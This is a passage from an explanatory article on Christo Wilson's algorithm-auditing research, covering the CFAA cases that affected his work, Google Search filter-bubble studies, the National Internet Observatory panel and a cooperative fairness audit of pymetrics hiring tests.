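In March 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. Wilson announced this as a victory, and in practice it was one. But the court dismissed the case because it read the law as already allowing the planned research, and it did not strike down any part of the law. Courts elsewhere could still interpret the act differently.

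The Supreme Court took up the same law a few months later in *Van Buren v. United States*, and the four researchers filed a brief. A police officer had accepted money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. In June 2021 the court ruled that he had not violated the act, because a person who is entitled to information does not exceed their access by using it for a forbidden purpose.

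Wilson wrote that the decision had "largely lifted the cloud of uncertainty" over terms of service, and noted that it cited *Sandvig*. Some uncertainty remains, because the court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can limit a person's access, or whether a contract or written policy can too. A company can also still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

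Contract terms had already restricted the Uber study. Chen and colleagues wanted data from the drivers' app, but did not collect it because Uber required drivers to sign an agreement that banned doing so. They also could not publish their data because of Uber's terms of service, and offered other researchers only a portion of it on request.

### Test accounts and real people

Researchers control everything about their test accounts, so they can find the cause of a difference between two of them. But a week or a month of automated activity is a poor imitation of a real person's years of searches and purchases. In the price study, real users of Newegg and Sears got results that differed noticeably from those of the control searches, and Sears tended to show them cheaper products first. None of the test accounts reproduced these differences, so the researchers could not explain them.

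Test accounts also cannot show how people respond. Researchers can script a program to click on Fox News 24 times a day, but that doesn't show which links a conservative or a liberal would choose from the same page.

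## Evidence from real users and from inside a company

To find out what people choose from the results they get, Wilson's group asked volunteers to install a browser extension. Robertson, the doctoral student Wilson advised with Lazer, was first author of the main search studies that used this method.

The extension saves each page of search results that a volunteer sees and separately records the websites they visit. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both search for "minimum wage". If Google gives them links to different news sites, its algorithm may be treating them differently. If it gives them the same links and they click on different ones, the difference comes from their own choices.

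In real searches, volunteers choose their own words. One might type "minimum wage increase" and another "minimum wage job losses", and their results would differ even if Google knew nothing about either of them. Researchers who use test accounts can make every account search for the same words, but those who study volunteers have to adjust statistically for differences in wording.

### Scoring the politics of a results page

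In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) used a browser extension to collect search results from 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration. To measure the politics of those results, they scored each website based on who shared its links on Twitter, using accounts they had matched to voter registration records. A site that only Democrats shared scores -1, and one that only Republicans shared scores 1. A score of 0 means equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared the site, which does not make it neutral.

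People pay most attention to the top of a page, so the researchers also gave more weight to the higher results. They took the average score of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, then averaged those averages. Suppose a page has three news sites that score -0.3, 0 and 0.6, in that order. Their ordinary average is 0.1. The running averages are -0.3, -0.15 and 0.1, so the weighted score is about -0.12. In reverse order, the same sites would have a weighted score of about 0.33.

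Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of filter bubbles. Results lower on the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average page to the right of its unweighted score. The direction and size of a page's lean depended on the search.

### What Google showed and what people chose

The larger study appeared in *Nature* in May 2023. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022).

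The study covered October to December 2018 and April to December 2020, periods that included a midterm and a presidential election. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*, reports final counts of 102,114 pages of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020. A Rutgers University release, *Are search engines bursting the filter bubble?* (2023), gives a total of 1,021 participants, which matches the number who shared their browsing history in the earlier version (333 in the first period and 688 in the second).

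Robertson and colleagues distinguished three things:

- Exposure is the set of links on the results pages a person saw.
- A follow is a visit to one of those links soon after the search.
- Overall engagement covers all the web pages a person visited, including those they reached without Google.

In 2018, the researchers measured follows from the activity log that Google keeps for each account. Google had changed the log by 2020, so they built a tool that recorded which browser tab was active. They measured overall engagement from the browser's own history. They scored news sites with the Twitter measure from the 2018 study, and asked participants to place themselves on a seven-point scale from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican".

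The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were on the scale from -1 to 1.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them (exposure) | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from the results (follows) | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited (overall engagement) | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both periods, the gap was smallest in what Google showed people and largest in what they visited overall. The exposure gap in 2020 was close to the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and the engagement gap was about the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The three rows are not perfectly comparable, because only the exposure scores gave extra weight to higher-ranked results.

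Even the largest gap, between the two groups' overall reading in 2018, is modest. It is about a quarter of the distance between *The Washington Post* and Fox News, which are 0.84 apart on this scale. Individuals vary a lot around these averages, but the averages aren't evidence that most strong partisans read entirely different news sources.

The small differences in exposure mostly disappeared when Robertson and colleagues controlled for people's search queries and characteristics such as age and education. Differences in follows persisted more. Strong Republicans still opened more right-leaning sources than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents in what they opened from Google, but they visited more left-leaning news overall.

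The researchers also counted visits to 2,962 sites that earlier researchers or the rating company NewsGuard had judged unreliable. Such a site appeared on 2.05% of the average participant's results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. Unreliable news made up a larger share of what people opened from Google (2.36% and 2.03%) and of their overall engagement (3.03% and 1.86%). A results page counted even if only one link on it was unreliable, so this comparison probably overstates how much unreliable news Google showed people.

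In 2020, about 7% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites from Google. Strong Republicans engaged with more unreliable news than independents did in both periods, although Google did not consistently show them more of it.

### What this means for filter bubbles

Taken with the 2013 experiments, this is strong evidence that Google was not putting its users in partisan filter bubbles for news. A history of clicking on Fox News did not noticeably change the ranking for test accounts, and the everyday results of partisan volunteers were similar too. Lazer told Stening that Google could plausibly please people by favoring the news sites they already visit, but doesn't. Wilson concluded that "we should probably be focusing on other kinds of problems."

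The study supports less strongly the broader claim that users' own choices, rather than algorithms, determine what they read. Robertson and colleagues treated the wording of a search as the user's choice, but Google suggests searches as people type, and Wilson's group had audited those suggestions in 2019. Some visits outside Google also begin with a recommendation from another algorithm, for instance on social media.

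It is also unclear why people aged 65 and over got somewhat more right-leaning results, a difference that remained after the researchers accounted for their searches. Yotam Shmargad, a computational social scientist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online* that there might be some algorithmic bias between age groups even if there is little between parties. Alternatively, the statistical summary of people's searches may have missed some differences in what older people look for.

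The study covered only desktop computers and the first page of results, and it scored whole websites, so it could not detect a misleading article on a generally reliable site. The participants were also not a random sample of Americans. In 2018 the researchers recruited a disproportionate number of strong partisans, because people who read a lot of partisan news are rare, and in 2020 they relied on survey respondents who were willing to install the extension.

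Katherine Ognyanova of Rutgers, a co-author, said that the findings of similar results for both parties do not let Google "off the hook", since Google still shows people partisan and unreliable information.

Wilson and Robertson reached a similar conclusion about YouTube in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2023), written with Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues. They found that most views of alternative and extremist videos came from a small group who already held resentful attitudes, and that YouTube rarely recommended these videos to people who did not subscribe to channels of this kind. The data are from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, so they cannot rule out that the algorithm drew people to such videos earlier.

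### The National Internet Observatory

Each of these studies needed its own extension and volunteers, and data collection stopped when the study ended. In October 2021, Wilson, Lazer and Choffnes won $15.7 million from the National Science Foundation to build a permanent panel that other researchers could also use. The foundation added a $500,000 supplement in 2023.

The need had grown because companies such as Facebook and Twitter had restricted the official channels through which researchers got data. Companies can also release data selectively. Robertson told Scientific American that it makes more sense "to go straight to the user".

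The Observatory's browser extension went into use in November 2022. According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part in total, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active at a time. Stening had described a plan for tens of thousands of volunteers in *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*. The active panel is smaller than that, but it is several times larger than the one in the *Nature* study.

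The extension records which sites people visit and for how long, and saves copies of selected pages. Phone apps collect data on mobile use, which the search studies did not cover. According to the National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026), researchers can already apply for access to Google and Bing results, including AI summaries, and to participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini.

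Wilson describes the panel as large and representative. But the Observatory recruits at least partly through online advertisements, and people who agree to have their browsing recorded may differ from those who refuse. Researchers can use surveys of the participants to correct for differences in age or education, but not for every difference in how private or trusting people are.

Participants must be adults living in the United States. They go through a consent process that explains what the software collects. The National Internet Observatory's *Join Today!* offers $10 for using one of its phone apps for at least 30 days. The extension does not record activity in private browsing windows, so participants can use them to keep some of their browsing from being collected.

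The National Internet Observatory replaces names with numbers but does not promise anonymity. A person who searches for their own name, for example, puts it in the data. Participants in the group's earlier YouTube study could ask the researchers to delete everything the extension had collected, but the Observatory's *FAQ* warns that it will keep participants' data indefinitely, even if they withdraw.

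These risks help explain the rules for outside researchers. Applicants must work at an academic institution, complete ethics training and get their institution to sign a data use agreement. They then analyze the data on Northeastern's computers and can take away only aggregated results that identify nobody. The FAQ also mentions access for journalists, but the current call for proposals is for academics only.

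The National Internet Observatory's *Approved Projects* page lists more than 50 projects, many of them about AI. One at Princeton will look for filter bubbles in people's private browsing and test whether chatbots push users toward or away from balanced information. Another, at Stanford, will examine the quality of health searches and the AI summaries that come with them. The *Nature* study's data predate these tools, so its reassuring result about Google's links may not apply to answers that a chatbot writes for one person.

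The listed end date of both grants, September 30, 2026, has passed. The Observatory was still training researchers to use its data that year, with a tutorial in May and a workshop in August. It has no planned end date, and its call for proposals describes data collection as ongoing. But the only funder it names is the National Science Foundation, so it is unclear who will pay for the work now.

### The audit of pymetrics

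A panel of volunteers reveals little about a hiring system, because applicants may see only whether they got an interview, and a browser extension cannot record how the software scored them or anyone else. In 2020, Wilson and Mislove led a cooperative audit, in which a company gives auditors access to its code, data or staff.

The company was pymetrics, which makes hiring tests in the form of short computer games. A client's successful employees play the games first, and pymetrics trains a model to recommend applicants whose results resemble theirs. This method could reproduce past discrimination. If most of the successful employees are men, the model may learn to favor traits that are more common among men, even if an applicant's gender isn't one of its inputs.

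To prevent this, pymetrics tests each model on people whose gender and ethnicity it knows before deploying the model. It applies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal hiring guidelines. Under this rule, a selection rate for any group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination.

Suppose a model recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 22 of 100 women (22%). The ratio is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73, so the model fails. If it recommended 27 women, the ratio would be 0.9 and it would pass.

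Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The auditors and pymetrics had agreed in advance on the questions, including whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used demographic data directly to make predictions, and whether an employee could bypass the checks by mistake or on purpose. The auditors examined the source code and tested the software with data. They concluded that the company had implemented its fairness test as it claimed, and it passed the audit.

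That conclusion is much narrower than "the tests are fair". The audit did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Passing the four-fifths rule does not show that they do, since a program that chose applicants by coin toss would normally pass too. A model that passes before it is put into use can also treat groups unequally later if the real applicants differ from the people in the company's test data.

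The rule also works only if a company knows which group each person belongs to. Avijit Ghosh, one of the auditors, studied a related problem with Ritam Dutt and Wilson in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021). Some systems meant to rank people fairly rely on guesses about their demographics. They found, as Wilson put it in his log, that errors in those guesses "completely undermine the fairness guarantees".

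The obvious objection to the audit is that pymetrics paid for it. Wilson lists a grant of $104,465 from the company, running from March 26 to July 31, 2020. Four of the paper's eight authors, including pymetrics co-founder Frida Polli, worked for the company. An auditor who hopes for more contracts has a reason to be lenient, and a company can steer an audit toward questions it expects to answer well.

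The authors defend the audit by saying that the Northeastern team conducted it independently, that the team's payment did not depend on the findings, and that the team was free to publish them. Wilson has also disclosed the size of the grant on his website. These safeguards make it less likely that the auditors hid a bad result. They do less to prevent the company from influencing which questions are asked, because a company that volunteers for an audit can decline one that covers more than it wants to reveal. Outsiders also cannot repeat the audit without the same access, whereas anyone could in principle repeat the experiments with test accounts.

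### Wilson's views on transparency and regulation

In his Klein Lecture at Northeastern in April 2023, Wilson argued for greater transparency. He said companies have a great deal of information about people, who know little about how companies use it. He thinks transparency has to come first because it allows people to call "bad actors to account". His example was drivers for Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, who work for an algorithm instead of a human boss.

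He was less hopeful about Congress. He called its hearings with technology executives "incredibly disappointing", because the executives deny the problems and lawmakers fail to act on what they hear. This suggests that transparency has a limit, since an audit can reveal a problem but someone with power over the company still has to make it change.

In November 2021, Wilson spoke on a panel of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about how auditing can make algorithms more transparent and accountable. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) lists him as a member of its scientific panel on global standards for AI auditing. Such standards could help with the weakness of the pymetrics audit if they prevented companies from choosing which questions an auditor may ask.

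In some areas he now supports rules that go beyond disclosure. He argued for standards in digital advertising in a 2023 law journal article. In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025), he and four co-authors, including the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, addressed interfaces that manipulate people into spending more or giving up more data. Wilson calls the proposed remedy "design loyalty".
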